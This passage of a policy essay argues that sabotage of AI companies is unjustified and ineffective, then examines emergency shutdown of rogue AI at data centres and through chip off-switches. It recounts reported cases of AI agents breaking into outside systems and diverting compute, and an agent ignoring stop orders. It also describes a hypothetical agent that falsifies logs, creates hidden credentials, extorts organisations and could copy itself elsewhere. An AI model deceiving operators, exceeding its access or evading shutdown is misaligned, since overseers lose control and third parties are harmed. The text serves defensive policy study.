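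Later research has weakened this finding. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that success rates since 2010 had fallen to under 34 percent for non-violent campaigns and about 8 percent for violent ones, so peaceful methods kept their advantage but usually failed. Critics also object to the classification, because a campaign that Chenoweth and Stephan counted as non-violent could include a good deal of rioting as long as it did not rely on armed force. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Campaigners may also choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak, in which case that weakness explains part of their success.

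None of these campaigns closely resembles the attacks on AI. Chenoweth and Stephan included only movements with at least a thousand participants, and most of the governments those movements opposed were undemocratic. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, a 2006 study by the political scientist Max Abrahms, covers cases closer to the attacks of 2026. It examined 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. The 28 groups had money and members, so a lone attacker would probably achieve even less.

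An attack might still help indirectly by changing public opinion. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protest in the United States in the 1960s and found that its effect on voting depended on who was violent. Counties near non-violent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Violence by protesters moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans in 1968. He used rainfall as an instrumental variable for the second estimate, because rain keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change how they vote.

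The experimental evidence is less clear. In six experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, participants supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. A 2021 meta-analysis by Nima Orazani and colleagues combined studies in which people read about a protest and then rated its cause. Non-violent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12, so it may have had no effect.

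Other researchers have asked whether a radical wing makes moderates look more reasonable. Brent Simpson and colleagues tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical group that used tactics such as destroying property. A radical group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

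That is the best evidence a defender of sabotage has, but it is weak. The motorway protesters disrupted traffic but destroyed nothing. The experiments measured support for a moderate group minutes after people read a description of it, not whether a government changed its policy. The benefit also depends on the public seeing moderates and radicals as separate, which is hard when journalists discover that an attacker had posted in a moderate group's forum. On balance, peaceful campaigning probably helps a cause, while violence does little for it and sometimes harms it badly. The evidence is much stronger against violence towards people than against damage to property.

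### Weighing the harm

If the third premise fails, so does the fourth, because the attack averts no harm that could outweigh the damage it does. Even if an attack would lower the risk a little, saboteurs would be weighing harm they are sure to cause against a benefit they can only guess at, and they tend to underestimate the harm.

In June 2026 a London judge sentenced four members of the British protest group Palestine Action to several years in prison for raiding a factory of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. According to *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory* (Melley, 2026), they smashed equipment to disrupt the production of weapons they feared would kill people in Gaza, causing £1.2 million of damage. A clash with guards and police left an officer with a broken back. The judge found that the crime had a "terrorist connection" because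 the four had tried to stop the company from operating or to force the government to stop its production. People who set out to break machines cannot control how guards, police or their own companions will act if a fight breaks out.

Philosophers who write about self-defence usually require more than benefits that outweigh the harms. The force must be necessary and proportionate, it must have a reasonable chance of success, and its target must be responsible for the threat. A cleaner or a night guard at a data centre bears very little responsibility. Executives bear more, but injuring one would not end the threat if his company replaced him. The requirement of a reasonable chance of success also explains why even a huge danger does not justify every response. For example, someone who thinks a member of a crowd might be carrying a bomb, but has no idea which one, is not justified in firing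 into the crowd, because he is unlikely to stop the bomber.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, holds that none of these calculations should decide the matter. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that violence doesn't work and would be immoral even if it did. One of his readers replied that states depend on violence and that rebellion against a corrupt state requires it. This is a fair objection to the word "never", since most people approve of some revolutions, but it has little force in a country where opponents of AI can vote, sue, publish and demonstrate.

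### Acting on private judgement

The fifth premise lets each person decide alone whether the other four are true. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why this goes wrong even when everyone means well, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overrates its value is likely to take it, so such steps happen more often than they should.

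Suppose an act of sabotage would do more harm than good, and ten groups are independently considering it. Each judges carefully and has only a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act, but if one does act, the others cannot undo it. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65 percent. With fifty groups, it is over 99 percent.

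The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. People who fear AI often read the same books and forums, so their mistakes are probably similar. If all ten groups always reached the same decision, the chance would be only 10 percent, and the true figure lies between that and the calculated one. But shared mistakes are also harder to catch, because a group that asks the others for a second opinion will hear its own error repeated.

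Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should ask what all the well-meaning actors would decide together, for instance by majority vote, and go along with that. The drawback is that a lone dissenter who is right will also hold back, which can be serious when the decision is whether to publish a secret. The opposite risk, that a lone dissenter who is wrong will act, is harder to accept when the act may injure people and nobody can reverse it.

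The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies too. If several of them can each build a dangerous system, the one that most underrates the danger will probably build it first. This is a good reason to take the decision away from individual companies, but it doesn't justify sabotage, because a saboteur would also be acting on his own estimate of the danger.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable enforcement is better than chaotic punishment but denied that only states can provide it. He argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the 1640s was legitimate because it upheld norms that the king was violating. The example does show that force can be legitimate without legal standing. But Parliament's hundreds of members debated what to do and had to persuade one another, whereas a lone arsonist has consulted nobody. There is also no settled norm against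 AI development for him to uphold.

### Two defences of breaking the law

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas defends some covert and even forceful law-breaking. She argues that the reasons philosophers usually give for obeying the law, such as fairness, justice and the duty to rescue people in danger, can require people to break it under serious injustice, even in a fairly democratic country. She also allows "uncivil" acts, such as secretly sheltering migrants or leaking government files, when open protest would fail. She requires people who break the law to respect others' basic interests, including life and bodily safety, and to look for the least harmful course.

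The duty to rescue is the part of Delmas's theory most relevant to AI. A passer-by should pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if he has to trespass to reach her. But he can see the child, and he knows that pulling her out will help. Experts disagree about whether AI will kill people, and smashing a server probably would not save them. Most of Delmas's cases also concern injustices that already have identifiable victims. Her argument therefore fits an employee who leaks evidence that an AI company is hiding a danger much better than it fits a saboteur. The leak gives the public and lawmakers information they can act on and leaves the decision to them.

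Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, defends property damage more directly in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), which is about climate change. Malm argues that emissions kept rising through decades of peaceful campaigning, and that admirers of the suffragettes and the civil rights movement forget how much those movements gained from their militant wings. He wants activists to damage property that burns fossil fuels, so that investors see such property as a bad risk. He admits that this is violence, but considers it far less serious than violence against people, which he opposes.

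The case for sabotaging AI lacks three features of Malm's climate case. Climate change is already doing measurable harm, and scientists broadly agree on its cause. Each tonne of carbon left in the ground helps a little, whereas stopping one AI company may not help at all. Malm also singles out the luxury emissions of the rich, as distinct from the emissions poor people need to live. A saboteur could rarely make a similar distinction in a data centre, where the same hardware may serve a chatbot, a bank and a hospital.

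His point about investors is better, since machine-breaking did discourage investment in revolutionary France. But the US government supports the AI industry and already treats threats against it as a security matter. A few attacks are unlikely to persuade investors that this support will end.

### The legal defence of necessity

Courts have their own version of the five-premise argument. The defence of necessity excuses a crime that someone committed to prevent a greater harm, such as breaking into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant has to prove that:

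- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- she actually believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Protesters seldom succeed with the necessity defence. In *United States v. Schoon*, decided in 1991, a federal appeals court ruled it out for all "indirect" civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. The defendants had disrupted a tax office to protest against US policy in El Salvador. The court reasoned that they always had a legal alternative, because they could try to persuade Congress to change the policy. State courts can interpret their own law differently. In 2019 an appeal court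 in Washington State held that a judge should have let a climate activist who had interfered with an oil pipeline present the necessity defence to a jury.

In their most famous success, crop destroyers relied on a related rule that is easier to satisfy. Lord Melchett and 27 other Greenpeace activists, tried in Norwich for damaging genetically modified maize, cited the Criminal Damage Act 1971. The Act gives a person a lawful excuse if he damages property to protect other property that he believes is in immediate need of protection, by means that he believes are reasonable. These beliefs must be honest but can be mistaken. The maize was about to flower, and the activists said its pollen would contaminate nearby crops. In April 2000 a jury cleared them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage, and in September a second jury acquitted them of that charge. Jurors do not give reasons, so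 nobody knows whether they accepted the defence or acquitted the activists because they disliked the crop.

The threat in Norfolk was close in time and place, and removing the maize would have ended it. A person who wrecked a server to prevent human extinction could not claim that the threat was that close or that wrecking the server would end it. British courts have also become less receptive to protesters who damage property. In September 2026 two supporters of Just Stop Oil appeared before a judge in Oxford for spraying orange paint on a university building. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), he ruled out two defences before the trial: that a conviction would interfere disproportionately with their right to protest, and that they believed the owner would have consented. Both defendants received suspended sentences.

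Stop AI tried to bring the question of extinction before a jury. Its members first planned to use the necessity defence for blockades in autumn 2024, on the grounds that "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone", as the group put it when announcing a trial date. The case that reached a verdict concerned a later blockade, on 22 February 2025. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

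One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computing at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. She did not deny what she had done, and before the trial her lawyer planned to argue necessity. He or she subpoenaed Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but a judge quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, according to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve about half. She began her sentence on 14 August and is believed to be the first person to go to jail for a protest against AI, according to IBTimes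 UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

Kaufmyn's case was weak on several of the tests. She and her co-defendants spoke of a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Even one year is a long time for an emergency in criminal law. The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can hardly have slowed OpenAI's work, and there was a lawful place to protest a few feet away. But the blockade drew attention to the group's cause, which was one of its purposes, and Kaufmyn had said she was willing to accept the punishment. Her actions therefore make sense as civil disobedience, even though they fail the tests for necessity.

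The defence would be even harder for a saboteur to establish, because he would have to meet the same tests after doing much more damage. If a jury would not excuse a retired teacher for chaining a door, it is unlikely to excuse someone for arson.

### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators blamed people who warn that AI could kill everyone. They argued that the warnings cause violence and that the people who issue them cannot consistently condemn it.

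Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* combines the two. The article argues that many people who worry about AI are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, and that on this view a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. It concludes that people who expect extinction have built "an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action". The writer accepts that they sincerely condemn the attack, but asks what they would do if persuasion failed and companies kept building. Mowshowitz collected cruder versions of the argument from social media, in posts that told people who fear AI to have the courage of their convictions or called them cowards who could not really believe what they said.

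Yudkowsky replies that a danger does not make a useless act useful. Killing puppies does not cure cancer, so a parent can reject it however sure he is of his child's diagnosis. In 1945, people who expected nuclear weapons to destroy the world worked for treaties instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it, because others would have opened more mines and built more bombs after any attack. He also points out that warnings about superintelligence are no less likely to be true because somebody might use them to excuse a crime.

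This answers the charge of inconsistency, which treats the first premise as if it implied the other four. It doesn't settle what Yudkowsky would say if sabotage did work, but he addressed that in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that people are good at persuading themselves that a harmful act serves everyone when it mainly serves their own wish for power or glory, so they should keep to rules against such acts even when their reasoning seems to favour an exception. This is the kind of ceiling the writer in Dossier said was missing, and a utilitarian can accept it because people who follow the rule will do less harm.

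Mowshowitz thinks critics fault people who warn about AI whatever they say about violence. If they support it, critics call them a danger that the authorities must stop, and if they condemn it, critics say they must not believe their own warnings and can be ignored. He explains that people stress that violence is ineffective because others might not see this, while nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong. Leaving out the moral reason is still a mistake, because a disturbed person who hears only that violence would not work may decide that he has found a method that would.

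The claim that warnings cause violence is harder to dismiss. Prosecutors attribute writings about extinction to the man accused of attacking Altman, and he had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier. If he had never heard that AI might kill everyone, he would probably not have chosen that target. But Mowshowitz says that none of the man's 34 messages on the forum explicitly called for violence, and that nobody knows whether the group's language influenced him or whether he joined because he was already afraid. Four days before the attack on Altman, a gunman fired at Ron Gibson's house and left a note about data centres, not extinction. Mowshowitz predicts that over several years most violence connected with AI will be unrelated to extinction.

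Even if warnings about AI occasionally push an unstable person towards violence, that alone does not show that people should stop giving them. Yudkowsky argues that leaders of a movement should tell their followers to stay peaceful, but that society cannot limit what people may discuss based on the worst reaction any listener might have. The same holds for warnings about vaccines, abortion or war, which have all had violent believers. How much harm silence would do depends on whether the danger is real, which public debate is supposed to establish.

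Mowshowitz also criticises how his own side phrases the warning. He wants them to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if they believe it. He defends plain statements of cause and effect, including "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and estimates of the probability. One of his readers objected that such statements cannot be separated from the accusation of murder, because the law punishes drunk drivers for deaths they did not intend. The reader has a point, since anyone who hears that building superintelligence kills everyone, and that Altman is trying to build it, can conclude for themselves that he is a murderer. Avoiding the word will not prevent that inference, but it does avoid telling an angry listener that a particular person deserves punishment.

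The heads of AI companies have given much the same warnings. Newton quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the attack, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Newton finds this request hollow from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI while his company fought attempts to regulate it, though he does not think Altman's words meant he deserved to be attacked.

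## Shutting down an AI system at the data centre

The people who run an AI system can stop it legally, and usually more precisely than a saboteur could. They have its passwords, know which servers it uses and can turn off one program while leaving the rest of the building running. In their October 2026 report, Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, from watching the system to cutting off its electricity. They put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

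### From monitoring to the power supply

**Detection** is the job of the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, the company that puts it to use. It fails if the system hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely enough. AI agents, which carry out tasks with software, have shown signs in tests that they can get round monitoring. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It now uses an AI system to monitor others and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. An automatic shutdown can act faster than any person, but false alarms will also trigger it, and a company whose customers keep losing service will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

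**Revoking credentials** means cancelling the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into other systems, or disconnecting it from the network. The developer or the cloud provider that rents out the servers can do this, and other customers can keep using the same model. But an agent may have accounts that no human knows about, and agents have already acquired and used accounts their operators had not given them.

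**Stopping the model** is up to the developer and cuts off every customer at once, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. It does not stop copies running on hardware the developer does not control. Such copies can be lawful, since some developers license their models to companies that run them themselves.

**Closing the facility** is the job of the data centre's operator. The operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, or the AI may have compromised its systems. A court can order an unwilling operator to act, but that takes time.

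**Cutting the network** would leave the servers running but unable to affect anything outside. The building's operator and the companies that carry its internet traffic would have to cooperate to close every connection, because a single missed one would keep the system online. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers for this unsuitable, untested or both.

**Cutting grid power** is a job for the electricity company, the grid operator or the government. It fails if the building has its own power, or if the system can use computers in another country.

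Officials would consider a power cut if the developer refused to act for commercial or legal reasons, if it could no longer act, if the system was using the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or if nobody could agree quickly enough that the system was out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all four problems by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. The chance of all four occurring together could therefore be much higher than if they were independent, when a 10 percent chance of each would mean a one in 10,000 chance of all four. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that researchers have already seen AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown.

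### A cyber agent on rented servers

To show how the early steps could fail, Colgan and colleagues invent a mid-sized firm that sells cyber operations. The firm licenses an unpublished model from a leading developer, trains it further for this work and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space or computing capacity. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments from them, which it calls consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out.

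The agent feeds the firm false activity records, so the firm notices nothing. Revoking credentials does not work, because the agent has been creating new ones under the firm's verified billing account and nobody has a complete list. The developer cannot stop the model, because its licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the servers.

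That leaves the operator of the data centre, who knows which servers the firm rents and can switch them off. The operator has reason to hesitate because the firm is a paying customer, denies that anything is wrong and may sue. If the operator refuses, the authorities have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues think court action is the realistic route whenever private companies will not act voluntarily.

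Switching off the servers would stop the agent but not repair the damage. The accounts it had created at hundreds of organisations would still exist, and another copy of the agent, or a criminal who found them, could use them. The authorities would therefore have to warn those organisations at about the same time as they shut down the servers.

Most of the example describes ordinary business practice. Companies already license models and rent servers, and a developer need not be careless to grant a licence that gives it no operational control. The least certain part is the assumption that an agent able to enter hundreds of organisations would stay on its original servers. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. They write that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the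 shutdown.

A court order to disconnect a data centre could take long enough for an AI agent to copy itself, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry a 200-gigabyte model in under three minutes, and a model ten times larger in less than half an hour.

However, the copy also needs somewhere to run. A hospital's office computers could store a large model's weights but could not run the model at a useful speed, which takes several AI chips working together. This dependence on scarce hardware gives the authorities some time, but they will have less if developers learn to fit the same abilities into smaller models.

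### Why the middle range matters

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. If the problem is minor, the company that runs the system can deal with it in software. If civilisation is in danger, officials might quickly override the legal and organisational obstacles, so the lack of a proper procedure would matter less. A moderately dangerous system could do enough harm for officials to want the power off, but not enough for them to ignore the law.

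This is a good argument for settling the procedure in advance, although it may apply only to a narrow range of systems, those capable enough to defeat the earlier steps but not capable enough to escape the data centre. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and cutting the power can help only with the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system would have much less to attack.

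During an incident, officials might not know which kind they faced. A system that appears to be in one building may have undiscovered copies elsewhere, so investigators would need to keep looking after the servers were shut down.

Some writers expect even less from faster shutdowns. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AI whose abilities grow abruptly and says that quicker ways to shut down servers or data centres might be "a minor palliative". That seems fair for a system that becomes far more capable than anyone expected before people notice, but it is too pessimistic about the cyber agent, which a cooperative building operator could stop in minutes.

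### Backup power

If someone deliberately cut a data centre's power from outside, its backup supply would normally take over, as it does when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent cases of data centres switching to backup power, and PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states, describes three in Virginia alone.

The largest sudden disconnection of data centres from the grid was on 22 July 2026. After a grid fault, data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched to their own supplies without warning. They had been using nearly 4 percent of the electricity that the grid operator, PJM, was delivering at the time. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

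PJM worries about these events because they suddenly leave the grid with more electricity than its customers are using. In July its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, with no significant effect on reliability for customers. Cutting off many large data centres at once could cause the same imbalance, so the government would have to involve the grid operator before ordering it.

A data centre can keep running on backup generators after it is taken off the grid. During heat waves, the US Department of Energy has used its emergency authority to let grid operators tell large customers, including data centres, to switch to their own generators, according to Spotlight PA (2026). This is meant to save electricity for everyone else, and the servers keep working. An order meant to stop an AI system would have to cover the backup supply as well.

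Some companies plan to depend on the grid much less. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would get most of their power on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Cutting the grid connection would do little to stop them. But some of this capacity may not be built. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest projects, a 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle, and the decision could delay the campus for years.

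The data centre's operator can turn off both the grid supply and the backup power, but the electricity company controls only the grid supply. This is why Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop", and why the operator's cooperation matters so much.

### Finding the hardware

Switching off a server requires knowing where it is. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than the places that could have produced it.

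Barnett and colleagues want governments to know where AI chips are before an emergency. Manufacturers and distributors could report where they send the chips, and inspectors could check that the chips in a data centre match its records. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither measure faced any technical obstacle. They also suggest gathering AI chips into a small number of secure, registered data centres, which they expected to take significant effort. They thought that chips that report their own location were much further from being ready.

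Investigators could use a register of chips to decide where to look, but not to tell which machines were running a particular system. To identify those machines, they might ask the company responsible for the system's internet address which server was using it. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic case, in which the system has spread to only a few data centres that investigators can easily find and shut off. In the pessimistic case, many copies are running on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Hidden marks in AI-generated text, or software that recognises such text, might help identify the copies, but Barnett and colleagues warn that finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

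They therefore also want to make it harder for a system to spread. Cloud providers, online financial services and websites that offer freelance work could check that each customer is a real, identifiable person. Security teams could look for software flaws before an AI system exploits them, and governments could ask the public not to help a rogue system. Identity checks would probably stop an agent that tried to open an account in its own name, but they would not have stopped the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example, which used the account of a real firm that had already passed them.

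Barnett and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for emergency shutdowns by starting to track AI hardware soon. They cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so governments that start late will have many more chips to trace. But they suspect that governments may not take the danger seriously until there has been an emergency, by which time the tracking would already need to exist.

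Some preparation costs much less than a register of chips. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the switch mainly as a set of procedures and protocols for quickly shutting down dangerous systems, whereas President Trump has spoken of "a little gear" that would stop a misbehaving robot. The procedures could specify who may order a shutdown at night, what evidence that person needs and whom to call at the data centre.

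Rehearsals would show whether the procedures work. Colgan and colleagues list an unreachable operator as one possible failure, and a company can discover that problem by phoning the operator. Rehearsals help less with an operator who refuses, though they might reveal the refusal early enough for a contract or a law to deal with it. Anthropic needed three days to withdraw its models in June 2026, which would be far too long if a system were spreading. According to Colgan and colleagues, current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

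### Hospitals and banks in the same building

A colocation data centre may house a hospital's patient records or a bank's payment system next to an AI company's servers. Turning off one customer's servers should leave the others working, but cutting power or network access to the whole building would stop them all. Some customers have a second site ready to take over, while others might have to use paper records or stop work.

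Other people may also depend on the AI system. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. If an electricity company or a hospital relies on a model, even a perfectly precise shutdown could do harm. Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safes in power grids, stock markets and supply chains to keep failures caused by AI systems from spreading. These fail-safes could also limit the damage when an AI system suddenly stops.

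The more harm a shutdown would do, the surer officials should be that the system is dangerous before ordering it. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm a dangerous system would do if it kept running, *s* the chance that closing the building would prevent that harm, and *C* the harm from the closure itself. Closing the building does more good than harm on average if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*s* × *H*).

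If *H* is 100, *s* is 0.8 and closing a shared building does 20 units of harm, officials should act only if they think there is more than a 25 percent chance that the system is dangerous. If the AI servers are in their own building and closing it does only 2 units of harm, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely during an emergency. But separating AI servers from other customers' machines would let officials act earlier and on weaker evidence, because a shutdown would do less harm. Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, because *s* falls if the system uses the time to spread.

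Barnett and colleagues propose registered data centres to make AI chips easier to track. The same policy could also separate AI from hospital and bank servers. A shutdown would still harm organisations that use the AI itself. They would need a way to work without it, and they should practise it, because an operator who believes that a shutdown will endanger patients will hesitate to order one.

A partial shutdown could spare some of these users. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, counts cutting off an AI system's internet access as one form of kill switch. An operator could do that and still let a hospital query the model. The operator could also return customers to an older model, or slow an agent enough for people to check each action before it takes effect.

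These options suit a system that is behaving strangely but has not tried to escape. They are a poor choice for one that is copying itself or falsifying its records, because a slower system could still do both and the operator could not be sure the restrictions were working.

### Bill Gates's objection

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate about kill switches misses the main danger. In a television interview in September 2026, he said that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that the discussion showed how "nontechnical" some people were. Osmonbekov's *'A billion deaths'* (2026) quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near", but Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that he is more immediately worried about people who use it for cyberattacks or bioterrorism.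 Giella reports that he wants policymakers to focus on mandatory monitoring instead.

Events in 2026 partly contradict him. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Anthropic found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies during security tests. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the Claude models had internet access only because an outside supplier had wrongly provided it, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get online. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. AI systems can therefore already get into other people's computers and use computing power for purposes nobody approved.

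There is much less evidence that people cannot shut AI agents down. Fortune also describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It kept going after she repeatedly told it to stop, but she was able to shut it down. An agent that disregards an instruction is less dangerous than one that can keep running after its owner tries to switch it off. None of these accounts describes an agent that moved its own model to a computer it had broken into and continued to run there.

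Gates is therefore right that operators can still stop today's systems, but his "not yet" is a weak reason to put off preparing. Registering chips, separating servers and rehearsing a shutdown could take years, and AI systems are improving quickly. Monitoring doesn't replace a shutdown, because if an operator uses it to detect an agent in a hospital's network, somebody still has to stop the agent.

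A shutdown could also help against cyberattacks, one of the dangers that worry Gates more. Barnett and colleagues want authorities to be able to stop an AI system that a criminal is using for a large cyberattack. Authorities could do this if the system runs in a data centre they can find. Gates's preference for monitoring makes more sense for bioterrorism, because once someone has learned from a model how to make a biological weapon, shutting the model down does not remove that knowledge.

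## Off-switches built into AI chips

To shut down servers at a data centre, officials have to find the building and get its operator to cooperate. An off-switch inside each AI chip could work without either, because a chip whose authorisation ran out would stop calculating wherever it was. Engineers have designed such switches in some detail, but nobody is known to have built one into an AI chip.

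### Why chips are a control point

People can copy data, algorithms and model weights at almost no cost, but chips must be manufactured. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why computing power is easier for governments to control than the other ingredients of AI. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so inspectors can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. They can also count the chips and estimate how much computing an owner can do.

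In 2023 only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States could manufacture the most advanced AI chips, and all three depended on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Few companies design the chips either. According to *AI chips*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and much of the rest comes from Google's and Amazon's. A rule that these three American companies obeyed would therefore cover most new AI chips. Epoch AI also reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

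In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and several small ones can train a model together over a network, but every chip passes through a short, well-known supply chain.

This control could weaken. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and specialists disagree about how far behind it is. Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so they can reach it with a smaller, less conspicuous stock of chips. Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari cites, thinks that AI compute is just ordinary distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling computers everywhere. This objection goes too far for the largest training runs, which still need huge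 numbers of specialised chips, but it is stronger against controls on running existing models.

### From a policy idea to a circuit

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues brought together the arguments for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). As Ansari reports, they discussed chips that would slow down or stop if nobody renewed their licence, but called enforcement of this kind "highly speculative". In another 2024 report, Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take about four more years to become common enough.

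In September 2025 the researcher James Petrie published a design for the off-switch circuit itself. That month Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, also called for kill switches in AI hardware. He told a conference that safety software assumes people can always cut the power, and that he wanted to make sure they can because "the models are really devious" (quoted in Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*).

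A year later Nvidia announced Sentry, which some headlines called a kill switch. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a security layer that monitors AI agents and contains them within milliseconds. According to Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, Sentry runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4, so an agent cannot easily interfere with it. Sentry helps data centre owners control their own agents. It does not make the AI chip need anyone's permission to run, so it would not help against an owner who refused to stop.

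### How Petrie's off-switch works

The off-switch described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses public-key cryptography, which relies on a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The authority keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. A signature is a code that only the holder of the private key could have calculated for that message, but anyone with the public key can check it. The chip's manufacturer would build the public key permanently into the circuits, so the chip would contain no secret for a thief to extract.

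The manufacturer would also spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block would go through the same steps:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. It takes its randomness from physical noise in a circuit called a true random number generator.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
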